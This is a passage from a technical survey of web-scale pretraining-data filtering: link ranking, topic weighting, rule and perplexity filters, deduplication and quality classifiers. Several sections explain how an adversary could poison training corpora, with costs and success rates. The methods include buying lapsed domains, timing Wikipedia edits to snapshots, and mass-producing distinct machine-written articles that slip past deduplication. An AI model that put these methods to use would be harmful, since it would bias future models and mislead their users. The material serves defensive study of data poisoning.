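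Preferring well-linked hosts would remove a lot of ordinary machine-written text, because nearly four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured came from the least-linked sites. It would also remove many small businesses and personal sites. It is weaker against an adversary, who can buy links. Common Crawl reports on its blog that search marketers already watch harmonic centrality because it affects how often the crawler visits a site. The most central hosts in the ranking by Badoni and colleagues also include Facebook, YouTube and LinkedIn, where anyone can post. Link patterns may be more useful for finding spam than for ranking sites. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study by Carlos Castillo and colleagues in which link patterns classified web spam better than page content alone did.

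### Weighting topics and formats

A builder can keep most kinds of page and change how much of each goes into training, instead of accepting or rejecting whole sites. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer for this. It labels each page with one of 24 topics, such as health or history, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial, news article or discussion forum. It might label the bicycle wheel page "Sports & Fitness" and "Tutorial".

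The researchers wrote the categories by hand and revised them after looking at how Llama 3.1 405B sorted sample pages. Running that model on a whole crawl would cost far too much, so they trained classifiers of 140 million parameters to imitate it, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from the large one. They merged some categories that the models could not reliably separate, such as comment sections and forums.

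To find the weights, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models (50 million parameters) for each set of categories, each on a billion tokens with the categories mixed in different proportions. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers on two tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They then fitted a statistical model to predict these results from the proportions and used it to search for the best mixture. They capped each category at 6.5 times its natural share so that the corpus would not run out of pages.

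Topic and format turned out to be nearly independent, so the researchers could find the two sets of weights separately and multiply them:

share(topic, format) = share(topic) × share(format)

If the search gives science 20% of the tokens and tutorials 10%, science tutorials get 2%. Multiplying the shares avoids a search over all 576 combinations, which would take a lot of compute and be sensitive to noise.

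Wettig and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens and averaged their scores on nine tests. Training on the unweighted corpus gave 51.6%. Topic weights alone gave 53.7%, format weights alone 53.4%, and both together 54.6%. Selecting pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores educational value, gave 54.2%, and adding the weights raised that to 56.2%. The gains from weighting are modest but useful, since weighting doesn't require judging the quality of any single page.

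They also found that a quality classifier works partly by changing the mix of topics and formats. Matching FineWeb-Edu's mix but picking pages at random within each category kept 84% of its gain. Doing the same with DCLM's classifier kept only 35%, so that classifier depends more on which pages it picks within a category.

The best weights depend on which benchmark they are meant to improve. Optimizing for MMLU favours science pages and academic writing, while optimizing for HellaSwag favours tutorials and pages on hobbies and fashion, so the bicycle wheel page would get more weight under HellaSwag. These predictions rest on a few small models and may not carry over to larger ones.

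Splitting pages by subject before filtering can also prevent losses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus that starts from 245 billion raw pages, bought from crawling companies or taken from a "high-value subset" of Common Crawl. Its builders first divided the pages into mathematics, code, science and technology, other English, and non-English. They calculated that the usual filtering rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the three technical groups, about 1.8 trillion tokens. Some builders also set a different quality threshold for each topic.

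Weighting is not designed to stop adversaries and can help them. A planted article that praises one aircraft maker gets the same topic label as a neutral article about aircraft, so the corpus builder raises or lowers the weight of both together. If the builder gives the topic 6.5 times its natural share, the planted article gets the same increase. A comment planted under the wheel page also gets the page's labels.

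*ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the weight of each topic while the model trains. Early on, it gives more weight to topics the model predicts badly, so that the model learns them. After 4,000 steps, it reduces the weight of topics that are still hard to predict, on the assumption that they contain more noise. With the letters scrambled in all pages on technology, the method gave better average results on language tests than ordinary training. Without the scrambling, it did worse than ordinary training on some tasks, and it was tried only on a 124-million-parameter model. It would probably do little against planted text, because fluent prose is easy to predict, so the method would not treat it as noise.

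### Keeping only pages from before ChatGPT

The simplest protection against machine-written text is a date cut-off that admits only crawls Common Crawl finished before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In Bestvater and colleagues' samples, the share of .com pages flagged as machine-written stayed at about 1%, roughly the detector's error rate, through 2021 and 2022. It rose to 1.63% in the first half of 2023 and has grown in every half-year since.

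The builder should date each page by when it was crawled, because a site owner can set the publication date to anything. An owner can put "2019" on an article from last week but can't insert it into an archive that Common Crawl made in 2019.

The cut-off is imperfect because it keeps language model output that some people published before ChatGPT, as well as human spam and propaganda from long before 2022. But it excludes anything written by the cheap, fluent models and agents that came later, and does so more reliably than any filter based on wording.

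A model trained only on pages from before the November 2022 cut-off would not know who has won any election since, how to use newer software, or that ChatGPT exists. The gap is now nearly four years and grows every month. A builder can fill it with newer pages, but the cut-off offers no protection for those. Using old crawls for most of the corpus and a short list of trusted sites for recent events would reduce the exposure, but it would cover the recent past much less thoroughly.

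### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

A cut-off date works only if the builder has the text as it stood at the time. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an adversary could exploit the delay. When a domain's owner stops paying the yearly fee, anyone can buy the name and put new content at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content.

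"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" studied ten datasets, mostly collections of images with captions. By buying expired domains that had hosted the data, an adversary could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.05%. New datasets were vulnerable too. Collecting the list for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains when it was released, and those domains cost under $1,000 in total.

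To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. Over six months, they identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though the researchers returned only error messages. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of cases. They searched two datasets for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none.

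Their proposed defence is a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes at all. The dataset's makers publish a checksum for each image, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards images that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their originals. Most of the other images still online had presumably been resized or saved in another format.

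Six of the ten datasets have since added checksums, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download program. LAION-400M's makers left the check optional because many users prefer a larger dataset to a safer one. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no checksums. The reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade.

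Web text is harder to protect. Common Crawl stores the pages it fetches, so buying a lapsed domain in 2026 can't alter the copy from 2021. But the next crawl will fetch the new owner's text, and the domain may still have its old links and its place on trusted lists. A checksum can't help, because pages often change for legitimate reasons and nobody holds a correct version to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only when it appears on many different sites. This would make attacks harder, because an adversary would need many sites, but it would also discard anything that only one person knows.

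Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that corpus builders use periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers usually undo bad edits quickly, but any that are live when the snapshot reaches the article stay in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict the snapshot schedule, usually to within half an hour, and that about a third of reversals took longer than an hour. They estimated that, if nothing else intervened, an adversary could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across 35 other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans would keep a real attack well below these figures.

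"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two changes to how Wikipedia produces its snapshots. Wikipedia could process articles in random order over 24 hours, so an adversary would have to keep an edit in place much longer. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles, as long as the adversary didn't keep restoring the edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. On English Wikipedia, editors undo about 50% of the edits they eventually reverse within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth of what remains after five minutes. Neither change would catch subtle edits that look valid to a human editor, and both work less well where few people watch the articles.

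Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper appeared. In January 2026 it dropped the mid-month snapshot, and its download page now marks the old files as deprecated and offers a new export in their place. Wikimedia apparently made these changes for other reasons. The public task for the new system, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives guaranteed service levels as the reason. Fewer snapshots mean fewer chances to time an edit, but each remaining snapshot matters just as much to the builders who use it.

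## Removing spam by rule and removing duplicates

A page from an acceptable address and year may still contain only a menu, or one sentence repeated two hundred times. Corpus builders remove such pages with rules that count features of the text, then compare the remaining pages and delete the copies. Both methods are older than ChatGPT, and their inventors designed them for carelessly written spam.

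### The C4 and Gopher rules

Most rule sets in use today borrow from two lists. Google researchers wrote one for C4, a corpus of English text from the April 2019 crawl, and published it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They discarded any page that had fewer than five sentences or that contained a word from a list of obscenities, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose. They also deleted lines containing the word "Javascript", because many pages include a notice to enable it. About 750 GB of text remained.

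DeepMind used the other list to build the training corpus for its Gopher model. The rules, given in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), required each web page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of the words had to contain a letter. Hash signs and ellipses could each number no more than one per ten words, at most 90% of the lines could start with a bullet point, and at most 30% could end in an ellipsis. The page also had to contain at least two of eight very common English words, known as stop words (the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with). According to *FineWeb2* (2025), the absence of stop words suggests boilerplate, gibberish or a page in another language, though their presence doesn't show that the writing is good.

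Rae and colleagues also limited repetition within a page, which they found often went with uninformative text. Their rules count repeated lines and paragraphs, and measure how much of the page is taken up by its most frequent two-, three- or four-word sequence and by repeated sequences of five to ten words. They preferred simple rules to a classifier trained on approved text such as Wikipedia, because a classifier might favour one group's way of writing and filter out dialects. They also avoided lists of banned words, because earlier research had found that such lists remove a lot of inoffensive writing associated with minority groups. Some builders have since kept these lists but applied them less strictly. *From Data to Device* describes a rule based on the proportion of listed words, so a page with one swear word is kept.

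Hugging Face used the Gopher rules at their original thresholds for FineWeb and added most of C4's. It left out the rule on final punctuation, which alone would have removed about 30% of the tokens, and searched for milder rules with a similar effect. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes how the team computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of a 2013 crawl, then set thresholds where pages from the worse version were more common. The three rules it chose from 16 candidates remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters, or if repeated lines make up at least 10% of its characters (a table in the same paper gives 1%). The search could not find a rule against fluent machine-written text because no program could write such text in 2013, so neither version contained any.

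Ettinger and colleagues filter Dolma 3 with the same kinds of rule, taken from the DCLM corpus, and two more from *MADLAD-400* (2023), a multilingual corpus. *MADLAD-400* lists "cursed" patterns, including words in spaced-out capitals, lists of shipping labels and fragments of lorem ipsum. Ettinger and colleagues discard a page if at least 20% of its sentences look suspicious under these rules, or if it has fewer than five sentences. Other pipelines add their own rules. The one in *FLUX* runs the Gopher list almost unchanged and also requires stop words to make up at least 20% of a page. Commercial laboratories may use rules they haven't disclosed. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists none for GPT-3 because its makers published none.

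### A keyword page and a chatbot's article

Suppose a shop publishes a page of forty lines, each containing only "buy cheap bike wheels" and a different town's name, to attract people searching for a nearby shop. The town names average six letters, and none has more than seven. Another site publishes a 600-word chatbot-written article on straightening a bent wheel, with twelve paragraphs and four short headings. The figures below for the article are typical of English prose of that length.

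| Rule | A page fails if | Keyword page | Chatbot's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (Gopher) | under 50 or over 100,000 words | 200 | 600 |
| Average word length (Gopher) | under 3 or over 10 characters | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Hash signs or ellipses (Gopher) | more than 1 per 10 words | 0 | 0 |
| Words containing a letter (Gopher) | under 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Stop words from the list of eight (Gopher) | fewer than 2 | 0, fails | at least 4 |
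| Repeated lines (Gopher) | over 30% of lines | 0% | 0% |
| Most frequent two-word sequence (Gopher) | over 20% of characters | at least 33%, fails | 4% |
| Most frequent four-word sequence (Gopher) | over 16% of characters | 75%, fails | under 2% |
| Repeated five-word sequences (Gopher) | over 15% of characters | 0% | under 1% |
| Lines ending in punctuation (FineWeb) | 12% or less | 0%, fails | 75% |
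| Lines under 30 characters (FineWeb) | 67% or more | 100%, fails | 25% |

The keyword page passes six of these tests. It has a reasonable length and ordinary words, and no line repeats because each names a different town. It even passes the test for repeated five-word sequences, since every such sequence includes a town, which is why Rae and colleagues measured repetition at several lengths. The page fails the other tests because it contains no sentences. It has no full stops or common function words, and one phrase supplies three-quarters of its letters. C4's rules would delete all forty lines.

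The article easily passes every rule, because the rules measure whether a page is made of sentences. This is unsurprising, since chatbots learned to write from corpora cleaned by rules like these. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reported in 2023 that a significant share of web pages were "machine-generated spam", mostly meaning keyword lists, boilerplate and strings of special characters, and adopted the Gopher rules to remove them. The phrase now also describes many pages that the rules were not designed to catch.

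In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) ran the rules of the first Dolma corpus, which derive from Gopher's, over 50 million pages that Common Crawl archived between 2020 and July 2026. About 32% of the pages had at least 200 tokens of English text, and 27% also passed the rules, so the rules removed only about 15% of the pages that were long enough. They then ran the Binoculars detector on pages that passed, and judged each site by 15 pages because results for single pages were unreliable. Of the sites archived in the first seven months of 2026, the detector classified 20.9% as mostly machine-written. A lot of machine-written text therefore gets through the rules. The share that gets through can't be calculated from this experiment, because they didn't run the detector on the pages that the rules rejected.

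In tests on sites of known origin, the rules cut the share of human-written sites that the detector wrongly flagged from 0.82% to 0.22%, and the share of machine-written sites that it missed from 6.0% to 1.4%. Removing menus and lists leaves the continuous prose that detectors need.

Carefully written adversarial text is at least as likely to pass these rules as the chatbot's article. A planted comment barely changes its host page's totals, so most of the rules will keep or discard the comment and the page together.

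### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter replaces counting with prediction. A language model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If the model gives four words the probabilities 1/10, 1/20, 1/5 and 1/40, the perplexity is the fourth root of 40,000, or about 14. In a scrambled list of part numbers, each item might have a probability of 1/5,000, which gives a perplexity of 5,000. The builder sets an upper limit and discards pages with a higher perplexity.

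Running a large neural network over billions of pages costs too much, so builders generally use an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it using counts of how often such sequences occur in a reference text. KenLM is the usual program for this. The CCNet pipeline, which *LSHBloom* (2024) names as the source of web text for the Llama models, trains its n-gram models on Wikipedia, so pages that read like an encyclopedia score better. The builders of ROOTS, a corpus in dozens of languages, also removed pages with high perplexity. Native speakers set the cut-off for each language after looking at sample pages, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023).

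A perplexity filter with only an upper limit works well against gibberish and badly against machine-written prose. A chatbot mostly generates words that are likely under its own model, and these tend to be likely under other language models too. The detector Binoculars therefore treats unusually predictable text as a sign of machine authorship, but the filter keeps such text. If 20 of 100 pages are machine-written and the filter deletes the 30 least predictable pages, all written by people, the machine-written share rises from 20% to about 29%.

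Rae and colleagues considered ranking pages by how well a model predicts their text. They decided against it because repetitive text is also very easy to predict, and because they worried about cost and hidden bias. A builder could also delete very predictable pages, but some of those are worth keeping. He and Govindan's method, for example, wrongly flagged an online Bible as machine-written because that text appears so often in language models' training data.

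Newer pipelines rely less on perplexity, and neither FineWeb nor Dolma 3 has a perplexity filter. In 2025, Yeongbin Seo and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs much less compute and no language model. It scores a document by how common its tokens are across the whole corpus. This method finds noise well, but chatbots use common and rare words in roughly the usual proportions, so there is little reason to expect it to catch fluent text that a perplexity filter would miss.

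### Finding exact copies

To find identical documents, a program computes a short code, called a hash, for each one and keeps one document per code. Ettinger and colleagues did this within each of their 104 crawls and then across all of them. The first pass alone removed 24% of the pool.

The first Dolma corpus used only exact matching to remove duplicates. *Dolma* (2024) describes deleting documents with repeated web addresses (53.2% of documents), then identical documents (14.9% of the rest), then identical paragraphs (18.7% of paragraphs). A Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0, kept track of the items already seen. Each item's hashes select a few bits to set to 1. If those bits are all 1 already, the program treats the item as a repeat. The filter takes little memory and never misses a true repeat, but it occasionally deletes a new item because other items have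 already set all of its bits.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, reports that a related Bloom filter method was far more efficient than searching for near-duplicates and repeated passages separately. It also notes that the two approaches define duplicates differently. A near-duplicate search compares documents with one another, whereas a Bloom filter compares each document with everything seen so far, so it can reject a page assembled from passages from many sources.

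### Finding near-duplicates

Two copies of a news article with different footers have different hashes, so builders need to measure partial overlap. They break each document into n-grams, which are overlapping sequences of n words. With n = 3, "loosen the spoke on the left side of the rim" contains eight, from "loosen the spoke" to "of the rim". Replacing "left" with "right" gives another sentence with eight, five of which are also in the original. The two sentences contain eleven different n-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/11, or 45%. Changing one word in a full-length article lowers the similarity far less. FineWeb uses sequences of five words and Gopher used thirteen.

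Computing this for every pair takes too long at web scale. The 12.7 billion documents that Ettinger and colleagues had left after exact matching form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a computer comparing a billion pairs per second would need some 2,500 years. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, avoids this by giving each document a short signature, so that similar documents get similar signatures. *LSHBloom* lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash.

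A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. The program hashes every n-gram in a document and stores only the smallest number. Across two documents, each distinct n-gram is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the stored numbers match if that n-gram appears in both. The probability of a match therefore equals the documents' Jaccard similarity, which is 5/11 for the two spoke sentences.

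One match proves little, so the program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b bands of r numbers each. It treats two documents as a likely duplicate pair if all r numbers agree in at least one band. If their similarity is s, a given band agrees with probability s^r and disagrees with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands disagree with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the probability of catching the pair is

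1 − (1 − s^r)^b

FineWeb looks for duplicates with 112 hash functions, split into 14 bands of 8, and catches a pair of documents if all 8 hashes match in at least one band. For a pair with a similarity of 0.8, a given band matches with probability 0.8⁸, or 0.168. The probability that none of the 14 bands matches is 0.832¹⁴, or about 0.08, so FineWeb catches 92% of such pairs. For a similarity of 0.5, a given band matches with probability 0.0039, and FineWeb catches only 5% of pairs.

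| Similarity of the pair | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | Dolma 3 (26 bands of 11) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More hash functions give a sharper boundary between pairs that count as duplicates and pairs that don't. RefinedWeb uses 9,000 per document, about eighty times as many as FineWeb. Hugging Face, which built FineWeb, judged that using fewer was worth some uncertainty near the boundary.

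FineWeb then joins matches into clusters and keeps one random page from each. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three share a cluster, even if A and C have little in common. FineWeb therefore deletes more pages from large families than the 5% suggests. Suppose 1,000 pages share a template and each adds its own text, so that any two are 50% similar. Two-thirds of the n-grams on each page then come from the template. For a given page and band, the template supplies all eight stored numbers with probability (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%, and pages where this happens all fall into the same cluster. Across 14 bands, a page has a 43% chance of ending up in such a cluster, so FineWeb would delete about 430 of the 1,000 pages. If any two pages are 80% similar, that chance rises to 99.9%.

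Such chains also delete legitimate pages that merely look alike, and some corpus builders check before deleting. Ettinger and colleagues compute the actual similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents, and use a much stricter MinHash setting for larger clusters. Their pipeline would keep nearly all of the 1,000 pages that are only 50% similar. Its last pass deletes passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words) that recur across documents, so it would still remove much of the template but keep the text that each page adds.

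*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a different check. After MinHash proposes pairs of documents, the model's builders count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, which takes word order into account. They accept that some pages will be wrongly deleted in exchange for speed and for catching more duplicates.

### Which copies survive

Corpus builders differ on whether to search for duplicates across all crawls or within each one. Hugging Face expected a search across all 96 crawls to give better training data, but a model trained on the result did barely better than one trained on data with no deduplication. The team had started from the newest crawl and worked backwards, which removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the pages deleted from one 2013 crawl made better training data than the pages that remained.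 The remaining pages had more adverts and incoherent keyword lists, probably because good pages stay online for years and the crawler finds them again, while junk pages don't last as long.

FineWeb therefore removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online unchanged can appear many times. This favours durable pages, which are often good, but a planted page that nobody takes down gets the same advantage. Dolma 3's duplicate search would keep only one copy of such a page. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, and they deliberately discard it. They later repeat pages with high quality scores, so a planted page would regain its copies only if the classifier rated it highly.

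Which copy a pipeline keeps matters when someone has altered one of them. Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled version, which is sensible when a site has corrected its own page but less so when another site has republished it with a changed paragraph. FineWeb keeps a random copy. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks documents by source and quality and deletes the lower-ranked copy, which gives some protection if the original comes from a trusted source.

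### Deduplication by meaning

SemDeDup, which Amro Abbas and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for pages that make the same point, even if they share no sequence of five words. A neural network first converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that documents with similar content have embeddings that are close together. The program then groups the embeddings into clusters and compares documents only within each cluster. With a billion documents in 100,000 equal clusters, this cuts the number of comparisons from about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹². When two embeddings are closer than a chosen threshold, the program deletes one of the documents. *Dolma* cites this work as evidence that removing duplicates makes training more efficient, but neither Dolma 3 nor FineWeb includes such a step.

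Embedding-based deduplication wrongly merges documents that are similar overall but differ in an important detail. Two reports of the same football fixture from different years may have nearly identical embeddings but different final scores. Leaflets for two strengths of a medicine differ in one number. Two articles that disagree about whether a bridge is safe will use the same vocabulary, and an embedding often reflects subject more strongly than opinion. A strict similarity threshold avoids most of these mistakes but also misses more of the rewordings the method is supposed to find.

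This method would probably remove more machine-written text than the others, because Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written websites are more alike in meaning than human-written ones. But if a thousand drivers each described the same faulty gearbox, it would also remove most of their accounts, just as it would remove most of a thousand invented complaints. The remaining text would give a model little evidence that the fault was common.

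### A campaign after deduplication

An adversary who wants future models to favour one aircraft maker might publish 1,000 articles. If they are all copies of one text, MinHash keeps one per crawl in FineWeb, and exact matching keeps one in total in Dolma 3. If they differ only in their headers and footers, MinHash has nearly the same effect in both corpora.

If a language model instead writes every article from scratch, all 1,000 would almost certainly stay. Two independent 600-word articles might share a dozen five-word phrases, such as "one of the largest in", out of nearly 1,200 different ones, a similarity of about 1%. Deduplication with FineWeb's settings would catch such a pair about once in 700 trillion cases, so the chance of even one match among the 499,500 possible pairs is below one in a billion. Only deduplication by meaning might remove some of the articles, and it could also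 delete articles that dispute the claim.

Checking for repetition can still remove a great deal of automated text, because AI agents don't always vary what they write. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, where bots had flooded some threads. The researchers excluded a thread if fewer than half of its comments were unique or if fewer than a fifth came from different accounts. These tests removed only 0.8% of posts, but those posts held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all the comments stored. The second test requires knowing which account wrote each comment. A corpus builder who has only the extracted text of a page usually doesn't have this information and would have to rely on the wording alone.

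## Scoring pages with quality classifiers

Rules and deduplication leave billions of pages that consist of complete sentences and have few copies. These include both clear explanations, such as one of spoke tension, and filler, such as three paragraphs of an estate agent's padding. Corpus builders use quality classifiers to separate the explanations from the filler.

To filter pages with a quality classifier, a builder picks examples of good text, trains a small model to recognise similar text, scores the whole pool with it and sets a cut-off. The model has to be small because it must process trillions of tokens, and its scores depend on the examples. The main open corpora differ mostly in who or what chose those examples.

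### DCLM's word-pair classifier

The DCLM team used fastText, an old and very fast program for sorting text into classes. It stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word and, in DCLM's version, for each pair of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages all these vectors into one vector v and computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

The program learns the weights w and b in training, and w·v is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The score lies between 0 and 1. It reflects almost nothing about how a page is organised. Shuffling the paragraphs of the bicycle wheel page would hardly affect its score, because only the word pairs where paragraphs meet would change.

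The team trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half a random sample of a web corpus that the team had rebuilt using RefinedWeb's recipe. *DataComp-LM* compares the result with other filters by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection and averaging its scores on 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is every answer correct. Without any of these filters, the model scored 27.5. Selecting the pages with the highest PageRank gave 26.1, and SemDeDup, which removes pages similar in meaning, gave 27.1. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6, a perplexity filter 29.0 and fastText 30.2. The team says it could not study how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

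The choice of good examples mattered more. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% of pages according to four versions of the classifier.

| Good examples | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |

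OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the team took its highest-rated posts. Looser cut-offs lowered the average to 39.8 when the team kept the top 15% and to 38.7 when it kept the top 20%. The team also found that people's judgments of page quality were of limited value in finding good training data.

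The full corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it, plus code and mathematics data, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66%.

### FineWeb-Edu's imitation of a larger model

Hugging Face used Llama 3 70B to score the examples for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. The model rated 460,000 pages from a 2024 crawl for educational value on a scale of 0 to 5. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the instructions, which list five criteria, none of them about accuracy. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts, and another for covering elements of education superficially or in a disorganised way. A third point requires a coherent page that introduces ideas from a school curriculum. The fourth and fifth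 are for clear writing, little irrelevant material and thorough explanation at a level suitable for children.

Hugging Face aimed the marks at school level because it did not want the model to favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. It then trained a small model to predict the marks, using a linear regression on the output of an existing embedding model that the team left unchanged. The team rounded each predicted mark to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more.

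On 50,000 pages held back from training, the small model had an F1 score of 82% at that cut-off. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, each would be 82%, and Llama would have given a lower score to nearly one in five of the pages the classifier accepted. This figure measures agreement with Llama, which may be wrong about a page.

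Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of high-end GPU time. The filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the dataset. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 37% on MMLU after training on a sample of FineWeb-Edu, compared with 33% after training on a sample of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. Hugging Face chose the cut-off of 3 as a compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and on tests of common sense such as HellaSwag.

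### Several classifiers, or a ranking for each topic

Classifiers trained on different examples pick largely different pages. Su and colleagues ran the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers over one crawl from 2021. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 1.15 million, or 10%. DCLM's classifier rejected 78% of FineWeb-Edu's picks, and FineWeb-Edu's rejected 84% of DCLM's. If quality were a single property that both measured with some error, the overlap should be far larger.

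For Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA used this disagreement to keep more text. It combined DCLM's classifier with two of its own, built like FineWeb-Edu's but with scores from other large models, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B. Each classifier sorts the pool into twenty groups of about equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A page takes the highest of its three numbers, so one placed in groups 4, 7 and 18 counts as an 18.

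The top group would hold 5% of pages if the three classifiers always agreed, and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, if they ranked pages independently. In Nemotron-CC, it holds 12.6% of tokens. Tokens and pages are different units, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the classifiers' top-ranked pages overlap little.

Su and colleagues then tested each group by taking an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished 70% of its training and training it further on 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that group. They used the results on nine benchmarks to merge the twenty groups into five levels. Only group 19 counts as high quality and only group 18 as medium-high, while groups 12 to 17, with 46% of the tokens, form the middle level. The public corpus includes all five levels, so users can decide how much of each to train on.

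The combined classifiers rated 25% of the tokens in a test on 13 crawls as high quality, more than double the 11% that DCLM's classifier rated as high quality alone. Models trained on the combined selection averaged 59.4 across ten tests, compared with 58.4 for DCLM's selection and 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu's. But combining the classifiers this way also makes it easier for an unwanted page to get in, because a single classifier's mistake is enough.

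The classifiers also replaced some older checks. Su and colleagues found that the usual rules and a perplexity filter deleted 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 3 or higher. When they applied the rules only to lower-rated pages, MMLU rose from 54.1 to 57.5 and the average of the other tests barely changed (60.9 to 60.6). Nemotron-CC therefore exempts high-scoring pages from the rules, so fewer later checks can catch the classifier's mistakes on those pages.

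Dolma 3 uses a fastText classifier like DCLM's, but Ettinger and colleagues rank pages only against others on the same topic, so the cut-off score varies by topic. If only 2% of shopping pages scored above a single cut-off for the whole corpus, that cut-off would remove the other 98%, whereas Dolma 3 would drop the lowest 40% and repeat the best. Ranking within topics keeps subjects that a classifier rates poorly, but it also keeps the most polished promotional writing in those subjects, most of which a single cut-off would remove.

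*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar system. Its builders give each of twenty tiers its own repetition rate, so they need a classifier that ranks pages well throughout the range, including mediocre pages. They labelled several hundred thousand documents, chosen from a sample of 522 million to cover different topics, formats and rough quality levels. They still use DCLM's classifier as the baseline in their comparisons. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses scaling tests to investigate whether a builder with enough compute needs any filter.

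### Machine-written text as the model of good writing

The good examples that worked best for DCLM's classifier were partly machine-written. They included OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic dataset, meaning that language models generated the text. The paper adds that the good examples are mostly instructions and answers to questions, with little prose like that in books or encyclopedias.

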